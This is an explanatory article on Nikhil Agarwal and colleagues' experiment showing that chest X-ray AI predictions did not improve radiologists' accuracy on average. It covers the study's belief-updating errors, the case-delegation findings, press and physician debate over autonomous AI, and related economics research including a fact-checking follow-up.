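# Reception and Debate over Nikhil Agarwal's Radiology AI Study in Economics and Medicine

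## The experiment and what it found

Radiologists diagnose disease from medical images such as X-rays. Much of their work is classifying images, which machine learning got better at quickly in the 2010s, and radiology became a standard test case for whether artificial intelligence (AI) will replace skilled workers or assist them. In 2023, four researchers released a large experiment on the question: Nikhil Agarwal and Tobias Salz, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Alex Moehring, then at MIT's business school; and Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard Medical School. The AI model they used was more accurate on chest X-rays than most of the radiologists they hired, but the radiologists did no better on average when they could see its predictions.

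The study appeared in July 2023 as working paper 31422 of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates economics papers before journal publication. It opens with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Yu, Moehring and colleagues published a companion paper on the same experiment, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, in *Nature Medicine* in March 2024. The economists kept revising the main paper, most recently in August 2026.

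In the June 2023 manuscript of *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) wrote in the abstract that AI predictions do "not uniformly increase diagnostic quality". By mid-2024, the abstract on the NBER's page for the paper read that they do "not always" improve performance, and since the November 2025 revision it has read that they do not improve performance "on average". The latest wording does not reflect a new finding, because the body of the June 2023 manuscript already reported an average effect of zero. It does rule out the conclusion, which readers could easily have drawn from the first abstract, that AI usually helps, with some exceptions. Between the first and latest versions, the sample grew from 180 radiologists to 227, and the share of them less accurate than the AI rose from almost two-thirds to 78%.

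### How the experiment worked

For the current version, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used 324 past cases from Stanford University's healthcare system, each with a chest X-ray and the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The radiologists worked remotely and used a slider to give the probability that each possible finding was present. For any finding they had not ruled out, they also stated whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something wrong with the heart or the middle of the chest).

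The predictions came from CheXpert, a model that a Stanford team including Rajpurkar had trained on 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. It takes only the image as input and gives a probability for each finding, so the clinical history is contextual information that only the radiologist can see. That history can matter a good deal when interpreting an X-ray. A cloudy patch may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough suggests pneumonia, while cancer is more likely if the patient has no cough.

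The researchers varied two things independently: whether the radiologist saw the history, and whether the radiologist had AI assistance, meaning a view of the AI's prediction before deciding. That gives four conditions, from the X-ray alone to the X-ray with both additions. Radiologists differ widely in skill and are expensive to hire, so it would have been costly to compare one group with AI against another group without it. Agarwal and colleagues instead had every participant work both ways, under three designs:

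- In design 1, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same case twice.
- In design 2, 33 staff radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 cases in all four conditions. They did so over four sessions at least two weeks apart, to let memory fade.
- In design 3, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then read them again with it.

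Design 1 gives a clean estimate of the effect of AI assistance. Unlike most studies of this kind, Designs 2 and 3 also record the same person's opinion of the same X-ray with and without the AI, which makes it possible to study how people revise their views.

Before starting, participants saw figures on the model's past accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and they had to pass a comprehension test. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Some participants in designs 1 and 3, chosen at random, could also earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference to their results. Unfamiliarity with the AI or lack of effort is therefore unlikely to explain the experiment's findings.

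Many chest findings have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors tend to order it only for patients they already suspect of having the disease. To score the answers, Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, each with at least ten years' experience, to read all 324 cases with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of their five probabilities exceeded 50%. In the study, "accuracy" means agreement with this diagnostic standard.

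### The results

The researchers compared the AI with the radiologists using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the finding receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that optimally combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's estimate scored 0.88, higher than 86% of the radiologists and modestly better than the AI alone.

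The 78% figure pools the two main findings, but the AI's performance relative to radiologists varied widely by diagnosis. It outscored 89% of them on atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) but only 43% on pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung). The result also depends on the standard used. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five experts' judgments with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI outscored only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. The Mount Sinai panel is probably the better judge, given its members' experience. Still, the claim that the AI was "better than three-quarters of radiologists" means that its assessments were closer to the panel's than theirs were.

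The study's main measure of the effects of added information is the distance between a radiologist's stated probability and the diagnostic standard, which is either 0 or 1. With the X-ray alone, the average distance was 0.226. Clinical history reduced it by 4%, a small but statistically significant gain. AI assistance increased it by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004. This estimate is close to zero and fairly precise, so an average improvement of more than about 2% is unlikely. Reading with AI also took about 4% longer.

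The average effect stayed small under most other ways of building the diagnostic standard. It ranged from a slight improvement (0.006) when the researchers used the experts' average probability without rounding it to yes or no, to a clear worsening (0.019) when they took the standard from participants who had seen only the X-ray.

The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions when they could see them. Average accuracy was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. When the AI's predicted probability of a finding was below 20%, seeing it brought radiologists closer to the standard, but when the prediction fell in the middle of the scale, they did worse than they had without it. AI assistance also improved the estimates of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was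 there.

Those losses mean that the radiologists were combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment incorrectly. Someone who reasons correctly can't expect to do worse with more information, because they can ignore any that is useless.

### Two errors in using the AI

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues adapted a model from the economist David Grether. It works with odds (a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4) and takes their logarithm, so that separate pieces of evidence add up:

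log odds with AI = *b* × (log strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds of the radiologist's own estimate)

The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the AI's prediction would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. An ideal reasoner sets both weights, *b* and *d*, to 1 and counts only what the prediction adds to what the radiologist already knows. The prediction is based on the same X-ray the radiologist examines, so the radiologist will already have taken much of the evidence behind it into account.

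Automation neglect means giving the AI's prediction too little weight relative to one's own judgment, so that *b* is smaller than *d*. The opposite mistake, giving the AI too much weight, is automation bias. Signal dependence neglect means treating the prediction as independent evidence even though it rests partly on the same image as one's own judgment, so the shared evidence counts twice.

Automation neglect on its own wastes information but does not make decisions worse. Suppose a radiologist's estimate is 20% and the AI's prediction contains new evidence that should double the odds, raising the estimate to 33%. A radiologist who gives that evidence a quarter of its proper weight ends up at about 23%, which is too low but closer to the right answer than 20%. Radiologists who underweight the evidence this way always move in the right direction and never overshoot, so whenever the AI changes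 their decision, an ideal reasoner would have made the same change. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for the case where the weight on one's own view is exactly 1.

Signal dependence neglect is a different error. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, and a radiologist studies a patient's X-ray and estimates a 20% chance that the finding is present. If the AI predicts 40% but reflects only information in the image that the radiologist has already weighed, the right estimate is still 20%.

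If the radiologist treats the AI as an independent second opinion, the calculation changes. The AI's 40% (odds of 2 to 3) is six times the odds at the 10% base rate (1 to 9), so the radiologist multiplies their own odds of 1 to 4 by 6 and gets 6 to 4, or 60%. The patient now looks probably ill instead of probably healthy, even though there is no new evidence.

Automation neglect softens the mistake without removing it. The researchers' estimate of *b* is 0.26. With that weight on the AI, and a weight of 1 on the radiologist's own view, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.6 and the answer is 28%. This is much better than 60%, but worse than the 20% the radiologist would have reported with no AI. (The estimate of *d* is in fact 0.88, which pulls the answer a little further towards even odds, to 32%.)

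The example also suggests why predictions in the middle of the scale did the harm. The two main findings were present in only about 15% of cases, so a prediction of 40%, though it looks noncommittal, is strong evidence of disease to anyone who treats it as independent. In the data, radiologists did raise their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, whereas an ideal reasoner would have lowered them on average.

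To test whether radiologists really make these errors, Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of the model to the cases that the same person had read both with and without AI. The version with signal dependence neglect fitted far better than the two without it, with a misfit score of 3, against 32 and 29. They then sorted the readings by what the theory predicted. In 22.5% of them, treating the AI as independent would push the radiologist in the wrong direction, and AI assistance increased the distance from the standard by 0.042. In another 25.1%, the theory predicted a gain, and the distance fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, where the theory allowed either outcome, the distance rose by 0.032. Weighted by their shares, the three effects sum to nearly zero, matching the overall average result.

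The researchers also considered the rival explanation that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise an estimate but not to lower one. This does not fit the results, because radiologists did lower their estimates, and benefited from doing so, when the AI's prediction was close to zero.

The evidence for automation neglect is less secure. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and the weights depend on how one interprets the radiologists' stated probabilities. In one check, they first corrected those probabilities for calibration (how closely a person's confidence matches how often that person is right). The weight on the AI then rose to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologist's own view fell to 0.64, which leaves very little neglect. Signal dependence neglect still gave the best fit of the three. The proof that automation neglect is harmless requires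 *d* to equal 1, and 0.88 is measurably below that, so some of the harm could come from radiologists discounting their own view once they see another. Agarwal and colleagues regard 0.88 as close enough to 1 for the argument to hold. In the June 2023 manuscript, the estimate of *d* was 1.10 and the weight on the AI was 0.29.

### Who should read which cases

If showing radiologists the AI's prediction often backfires, a hospital might do better to divide the work. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best rule for using the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI assistance. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and the AI's at nothing, and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

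For airspace opacity, the best rule leaves almost every case to the AI when a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Radiologists get more cases as that cost rises, but even when it is very high, they take part in only about 51% of cases and work without the AI in most of those. The earlier results explain why combining the two is rarely the best choice. AI assistance helps radiologists when the AI's prediction is close to zero, but the AI alone does even better in those cases. When its prediction is uncertain, radiologists do better without it. The researchers conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

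This conclusion depends on radiologists' errors in combining the evidence. If they combined it perfectly and a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the best rule would leave only 21% of cases to the AI alone and send the rest to a radiologist with AI assistance. Training that corrected the errors would therefore undo the case for separating radiologists from the AI, but the experiment did not test such training. The calculation also handles one finding at a time and assumes that knowing which cases the rule had sent them would not change how radiologists read. It scores both radiologists and the AI against the Mount Sinai panel, and under a standard less favourable to the AI, the rule would presumably send more cases to radiologists.

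These results describe the typical participant, but participants varied. On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists did better on average with AI assistance. Yu and colleagues looked for ways to predict who would benefit, using 140 of the radiologists and 15 diagnostic tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty, familiarity with AI tools and accuracy without AI did not reliably predict whether it would help someone. A hospital that gave the AI only to its junior staff, or only to radiologists who do not specialise in the chest, would therefore have no good reason to expect better results than if it had picked them at random. Radiologists' ability to judge their own accuracy may be a better predictor. In a later reanalysis, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) found larger gains among those who did this well.

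## How the press and physicians used the study

### Hinton's forecast and its record

The study opens with a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton's remarks at a 2016 machine learning conference in Toronto. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. He wanted people to stop training new radiologists because he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalled in *Fortune* that he also allowed for "10 at most", a deadline that has now arrived.

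Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, thinks Hinton had the expertise to make his prediction about reading images but not to give his advice about training. The advice has aged badly. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has about 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. The American College of Radiology expects the national supply to grow by 26% over 30 years. The physician Robert Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy*, reports that the number of students choosing radiology nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024. Even so, AuntMinnie's 2026 commentary *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* describes a US shortage that forecasters expect to last for decades.

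American radiologists' average pay also rose by over 48% between 2015 and 2025, to $520,000, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a 2025 figure of $571,000, presumably from a different survey.

All of this measures demand for radiologists, which is weak evidence of whether AI or a radiologist reads an X-ray better. Works in Progress gives three reasons why AI has not replaced radiologists: AI tools do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, regulators and insurers resist fully autonomous tools, and radiologists spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis. Only the first concerns accuracy. Hinton's narrower prediction looks much better. CheXpert dates from 2019, three years after he spoke, and it outscored most of the radiologists by the study's main diagnostic standard.

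In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together. The Decoder quotes him as saying that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy". The experiment's results fit this revised view less well than the original one, since its radiologists were no more accurate with AI assistance and took slightly longer.

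### Two opposite lessons from one experiment

The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the working paper's abstract as soon as the paper appeared in July 2023. The post's title, *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), emphasized the policy conclusion that hospitals should rarely have a radiologist and an AI judge the same case.

Wider coverage came in March 2024 with Yu and colleagues' companion paper. Harvard Medical School's announcement, *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?*, gave the answer "It Depends on the Doctor". Rajpurkar, a senior author of the paper, said there that AI helped some radiologists and hurt others, so developers should "personalize assistive AI systems". However, Yu and colleagues had found no reliable way to predict who would benefit, which leaves hospitals with little basis for personalising these systems.

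Susie Huang, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told The Harvard Crimson that she took the paper as a sign that radiologists' work is more complex than people think and that replacement is "actually quite far away". She may be right, but the experiment is weak support for this view. Participants only read chest X-rays, which the AI handled well, and did none of a radiologist's other work.

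*Politico* also covered the companion paper in 2024. According to MIT News' summary, its reporters led with the point that when the AI "produced a wrong answer, doctors were more likely to come to the wrong conclusion".

Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research in California, drew nearly the opposite lesson in their February 2025 *New York Times* essay, "The Robot Doctor Will See You Now". In the passages reproduced in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025), they argue that AI is outperforming doctors even when the doctors use it as a tool, and that giving physicians the tools and expecting improvement "doesn't work". They say this is because physicians are not comfortable with AI and "still doubt its utility".

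Rajpurkar co-wrote the study, so in the essay he was interpreting his own experiment. MIT News described the essay as two professors, from Harvard and Scripps, highlighting "a recent study by MIT researchers", but did not mention that one of the professors had co-written the study. Someone who knew the essay only from that notice would mistake an author's reading of his own results for an outside endorsement.

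The *Wall Street Journal*'s coverage was more neutral. In Laura Landro's article, as quoted by MIT News, Agarwal says that AI models and radiologists each have "their own unique strengths and areas for improvement". *Can AI Help Doctors Come Up With Better Diagnoses?*, a summary by Blueprint Labs, the MIT research group that Agarwal co-directs, reports the result without drawing a lesson from it, using the two-thirds figure from the first version of the paper.

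*Politico*'s account suggests that doctors defer to AI too readily, the *Times* essay that they resist it. The data fit neither very well.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so *Politico* was right that a misleading prediction can worsen a doctor's judgment. But in the fitted model, the radiologists gave their own view more than three times the weight they gave the AI's evidence. The losses also came mostly from predictions in the middle of the scale, which didn't favour either answer clearly enough to be called wrong.

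The essay's explanation, that doctors doubt AI, is less well supported. In the closing survey, only 16% of participants thought the AI inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to be helpful in clinical practice. About 60% had worked with AI tools before. Agarwal and colleagues also used a language model to sort the 104 free-text comments about the tool, of which 57 called it helpful and 2 suggested confusion. Participants may have been polite about the tool, and giving its evidence little weight could reflect a distrust they did not admit to. But the evidence that they underweighted it is itself weak, so it does little to show that doctors doubt AI.

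The choice between these explanations matters because they imply different remedies, but neither remedy would fix the error for which the experiment has the best evidence. In the earlier example, a radiologist counts shared evidence twice and says 28% when the right answer is 20%. If a hospital persuaded its doctors to trust the AI as much as themselves, the answer would rise to 60%. If it warned them to be wary, they would come closer to 20% in this case but lose some of the benefit when the AI correctly rules a finding out. Doctors need to learn how much of the AI's evidence they have already counted.

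### Dividing the work

Rajpurkar's remedy is to stop having AI and radiologists judge the same image. He made this argument in May 2025 to Beth Orenstein (2025), in *Getting Along With AI*, a feature for the trade magazine *Radiology Today*. That July, he and Topol set it out in an editorial in *Radiology*, the journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). They call the idea role separation, meaning that AI and radiologists do different cases or different steps. RSNA's press release, *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), describes three ways of doing this.

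In the case allocation model, a hospital sorts cases by how complex and clear they are, sending some to the AI, some to a radiologist, and the rest to both. For example, an AI might clear normal screening images and pass on the abnormal ones. This approach is close to the delegation rule that Agarwal and colleagues calculated, so the experiment supports it fairly directly. Rajpurkar told Orenstein he considered case allocation the most promising approach.

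In the doctor-first model, the radiologist reads the image, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up. In the AI-first model, the AI starts the job, for example by gathering clinical background from the patient's health records, and the radiologist then interprets the image. Agarwal's experiment tested neither model, because its AI only assessed the same X-ray the radiologist was reading and did not summarize records or draft reports. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves think AI must get much better at handling context before hospitals can deploy the AI-first model widely, according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*.

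The AI-first model also overlaps with AI assistance. RSNA's example is a trauma centre that uses it "to review chest X-rays overnight". If a radiologist sees the AI's reading of the X-ray before deciding, this is still AI assistance and carries the same risk of counting shared evidence twice. The order of work removes the problem only when the AI's step concerns something other than the image.

The editorial's case rests on the failings that the experiment's authors describe. Rajpurkar and Topol wrote that combining the work of radiologists and AI can lead to "automation neglect and automation bias", a passage quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes before hospitals reorganise, to measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes, with the results shared openly.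 They also suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical use.

Rajpurkar and his father also founded a company, a2z Radiology AI, in 2024 to build systems that look for many conditions across a whole scan. The market for such systems would presumably grow if hospitals began to let AI read some cases alone. Radiology Business mentioned the company in its report, while RSNA's release gave only his Harvard post. But Rajpurkar told Orenstein that the evidence of bias comes from narrow tools, and that broader systems like his company's "might completely change this equation" and make it worthwhile for radiologists and AI to work together.

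Two radiologists in Orenstein's article defended combining AI with human readers. One of them, Curtis Langlotz of Stanford, whom Agarwal and colleagues thank for collaborating on their project, still believes that AI and humans together do better than either alone. He reads recent results to the contrary as showing "the need to train clinicians to use AI optimally". The experiment did not test such training, so it can't refute him. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey described by Knowable Magazine, more than a quarter of physicians had received no training on AI, and only 11% had received a lot.

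Nina Kottler, of the private group Radiology Partners, noted that where a disease is rare, many of the AI's positive results will be false, but its negative ones will usually be right. The experiment is consistent with this, since the two main findings were uncommon and AI assistance helped mainly when the AI's prediction was close to zero. Kottler concluded that radiologists should use the AI selectively and keep overseeing it. Langlotz went further, saying that AI might work best without any human oversight on screening images that are almost certainly normal, so he and Rajpurkar disagree only about the other cases.

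The same pattern appeared in a debate on autonomous chest X-ray reading at RSNA's annual meeting in December 2025. Neither of two published accounts of the debate mentions Agarwal's study, but the speakers argued over the question it raises. Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania said that a chest X-ray is now a data point, like a white blood cell count, and that nobody asks a pathologist to confirm each count. For portable X-rays, he wanted the AI to report where the tubes and lines are, whether the lungs are better or worse aerated, and whether there is a pneumothorax. Radiologists would handle quality control.

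Warren Gefter, an emeritus professor at the same university, replied that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough. He cited an AI report that described an artificial hip on a chest X-ray. RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* reports that 68.4% of respondents to an informal poll sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. Although he argued against autonomy, Gefter accepted autonomous reading for narrow uses, such as identifying normal X-rays or screening for tuberculosis where doctors are scarce. According to Carey, in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, he also proposed more generally that AI should read the findings it is certain about and pass the uncertain ones to a radiologist, which amounts to case allocation.

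Some of the debate concerned newer generative models, which write whole reports. CheXpert only gives probabilities for a fixed list of findings, so it can't invent findings outside that list. Eun Kyoung Hong, the Stanford radiologist who judged the debate, estimated that 15–20% of AI-written reports contain unsupported statements. When she compared four generative models, the rate ranged from 5% to 55%. Hong thought that developers would solve the problem "very soon" but that AI was not yet ready to sign reports.

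### The case for AI alone

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla extended the question from radiology to medicine as a whole. They argued in an essay in *JAMA*, the AMA's journal, that autonomous AI will probably provide better care than physicians who use AI. Where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, they argued in a passage quoted by Medical Economics, it also "surpasses human-AI hybrids", so a doctor who steps in to correct the AI is likely to make care worse. They applied this to five tasks, including history-taking, diagnosis and chronic disease management. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, they expect autonomous AI in some clinical work by 2030, but payment rules, regulation and liability law are still based on human supervision.

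EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* notes that Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla runs a health technology company. Neal Khosla therefore has an obvious stake in whether insurers will pay for care without a physician, and Vinod Khosla may well have one too. Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist, has held a version of this view for a decade. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2016 article he co-wrote as a more nuanced form of Hinton's forecast.

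The AMA responded that same month with a framework that keeps doctors at the centre of patient care, as Owens (2026) describes in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. Under the framework, physicians "remain responsible for integrating clinical evidence" and for weighing competing risks (quoted in Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). John Whyte, the association's chief executive, also objected that some of the studies the essay cites were simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some contradict its conclusion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix News, 2026), which summarised a report in *Wired*. Emanuel replied that the essay was a prediction about four years ahead, by which time AI would have improved a great deal.

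Wachter conceded more, agreeing that AI will often beat doctors when someone has already assembled the facts of a case, and that doctors may hinder it. But he objected that patients often do not know which facts matter, citing an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a written clinical summary. He also objected that physicians do much for patients besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. He revisits these objections, alongside a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026).

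Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that the laypeople in that study were relaying someone else's symptoms, which a real patient would not have to do. They pointed instead to a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients by online chat. The physicians made worse treatment recommendations than the AI, even though they had access to its advice. This study answers the complaint about tidy written cases, but it is weaker support for the claim about hybrids. The physicians may not have read the AI's advice, whereas Agarwal's experiment displayed the prediction on the screen.

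In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a response from the University of California, San Francisco, Ranji also urged caution, but his reason was medicine's decades of experience trying to improve the quality of care.

Agarwal's experiment supports part of the *JAMA* argument, since showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not close the gap between them and the AI. But this doesn't mean AI should replace radiologists. Comparing AI alone with radiologists using AI leaves out the option of assigning some cases to AI and others to radiologists, as the study's delegation rule does.

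### Why both sides can use the study

People who expect AI to replace radiologists can point to the many cases that the rule assigns to the AI alone. They can add that the usual compromise, having a radiologist check the AI's answer, brought no gain on average.

People who don't expect AI to replace radiologists can point to information the AI lacked. Clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, and their judgment carried information beyond the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues grouped cases to which the AI had given similar probabilities. Within each group, radiologists working without the AI still gave higher estimates when the finding was present than when it was absent.

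*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a perspective in a radiology journal, argues more broadly for AI "teammates" instead of AI doctors. The experiment only partly supports that position. It shows that radiologists have something to contribute, but that when they saw the AI's prediction, they contributed less than they could have.

How long that contribution lasts depends partly on access to data. CheXpert had no clinical history because such records are hard to assemble for training. Someone has to review the text by hand to comply with American privacy law. Rajpurkar and Topol already assume in their AI-first workflow that the system can read a patient's records. An AI that combined those records with the X-ray would reduce the radiologists' advantage, but the experiment did not include one.

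## How economists used the study

Economists treated radiology as one case of a general problem. When an AI predicts better than a person but the person has information the AI lacks, the AI could either advise the person or decide alone. A common view is that it should advise, because the person can then use both sets of information.

That answer assumes human-AI complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Having different information is not enough to produce this. The radiologists knew things the AI did not, but seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average.

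Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to single diagnoses. They argue that radiologists and AI are substitutes on a given case, so a hospital usually does best to use one or the other. But a radiologist's job includes many tasks, and across all of them the two may still be complements, meaning that cheap AI readings could make a radiologist's time more valuable. An AI that cleared normal chest X-rays, for example, would free radiologists for difficult scans, procedures and conversations with other doctors. Whether hospitals then hired more radiologists would depend on how much of that other work was waiting. The experiment didn't measure these effects, so it can't show whether AI will reduce the number of radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether their advice applies to generative AI.

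### What other researchers took from it

Economists have cited Agarwal and colleagues in research on subjects including child protection, antibiotic prescribing and tennis umpiring. Three papers from 2026 are closer to the study's original question, and they draw on different parts of its findings.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for "data-generating process") reports an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation. It correctly describes the radiology result as no improvement on average. It also reanalyses the radiologists' readings alongside its own data and finds automation neglect in both. That agreement depends on using the same family of belief-updating models as Agarwal and colleagues, which the paper compares with others designed for "black box" information.

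*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of AI that detects blood clots in the lungs, also cites the experiment as evidence of automation neglect. The citation is accurate, but automation neglect is the less well supported of the two errors and can't by itself explain why the average gain was zero.

The other error, signal dependence neglect, is closer to the subject of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper on complementarity and the related error of correlation neglect. The paper compares the same three options as the radiology study's delegation rule and connects the choice to earlier economic theory on whether two signals are complements or substitutes. Signals are complements if having one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. Two readings of the same X-ray will often be substitutes, because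 the second adds little once the first is known.

### The wider record

Experiments in other fields suggest that the radiology result is not unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better alone, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better alone, as in the radiology experiment.

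The same three researchers published a successor limited to generative AI in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies. The first release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone, so there is no sign that generative AI has removed the problem. This figure comes from only 171 of the results, because few experiments measure how the AI does alone. The researchers also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage.

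Both analyses found that people did better with AI than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations in the 2024 analysis and 0.53 in the 2026 one. On this measure, the radiologists did worse than the typical participant.

*AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only weak support for Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal to separate the roles of people and AI, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory.

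### The fact-checking follow-up

The radiology study's delegation rule was based on the assumption that sorting the cases would not change how radiologists read them. But a radiologist who knows that the AI handles the clear cases may approach the rest differently. There are also too many ways to present a prediction, from an exact number to a coloured light, to test them all.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method that deals with both problems. It requires one curve, V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability x that it is true. The AI's probabilities must be calibrated, so that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer gives the AI every statement where that number exceeds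 V(x) and leaves the others to people.

The shape of the curve also determines how much of the prediction people should see. In the experiment, people were right about 73% of the time when shown a prediction of 24%, and 79% of the time when shown 81%. If the designer combined those two predictions into one message near 50%, accuracy would fall to about 62%. When the curve is convex, sagging in the middle as it does here, vaguer messages can't help, so it is best to disclose the exact prediction.

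This method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people hear. That assumption can fail when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. In the extreme case, people are certain about exactly the cases where the AI's prediction is certain, and can only guess when its prediction is uninformative. People shown "50%" would then be perfectly accurate if that figure combined cases the AI had rated certainly true with cases it had rated certainly false, but no better than chance if the AI's estimate for each case was 50%. In the fact-checking experiment, the correlation between people's assessments and the AI's was low, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. In radiology the two are highly correlated, so a hospital could not simply apply the method to chest X-rays.

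The experiment in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024) used statements written from Wikipedia, about 65% of them true. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had no internet access, while participants had a link to a Google search and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements with the AI's prediction on screen. The researchers used the results to estimate the curve, then used the curve to design five policies and predict how accurate each would be. They registered the second stage before running it that September, with 2,000 new participants judging eight statements under each policy.

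| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its prediction on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people do not see its prediction on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case and see the exact prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three rough predictions | 73.2% | 72.5% |
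| People decide every case without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. This was a demanding test because the researchers had not tried four of the five policies before.

Unlike the radiology study, which found that uncertain predictions were harmful, the follow-up does not advise against showing them to people. Its best policy sends people only the cases where the AI is unsure (between 33% and 69%) and shows them the prediction. But showing the prediction added only 0.2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

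The most likely reason for the difference is that the fact-checkers' evidence overlapped little with the AI's, so they had little to count twice. The practical advice from both studies is still similar, which is to let the AI decide cases where it is confident and rely on human judgment for the rest. The results differ more when the law or public opinion requires a person to decide every case. In that situation, AI assistance raised the fact-checkers' accuracy by 3.5 points, while the radiologists' average gain was zero.

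The fact-checkers would still have been right more often if they had copied the AI whenever it was confident. The researchers attribute this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting underuse of the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

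The radiology study found the reverse, that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence that the radiologists underweighted the AI is weak, and this part of the follow-up's analysis was not preregistered either.

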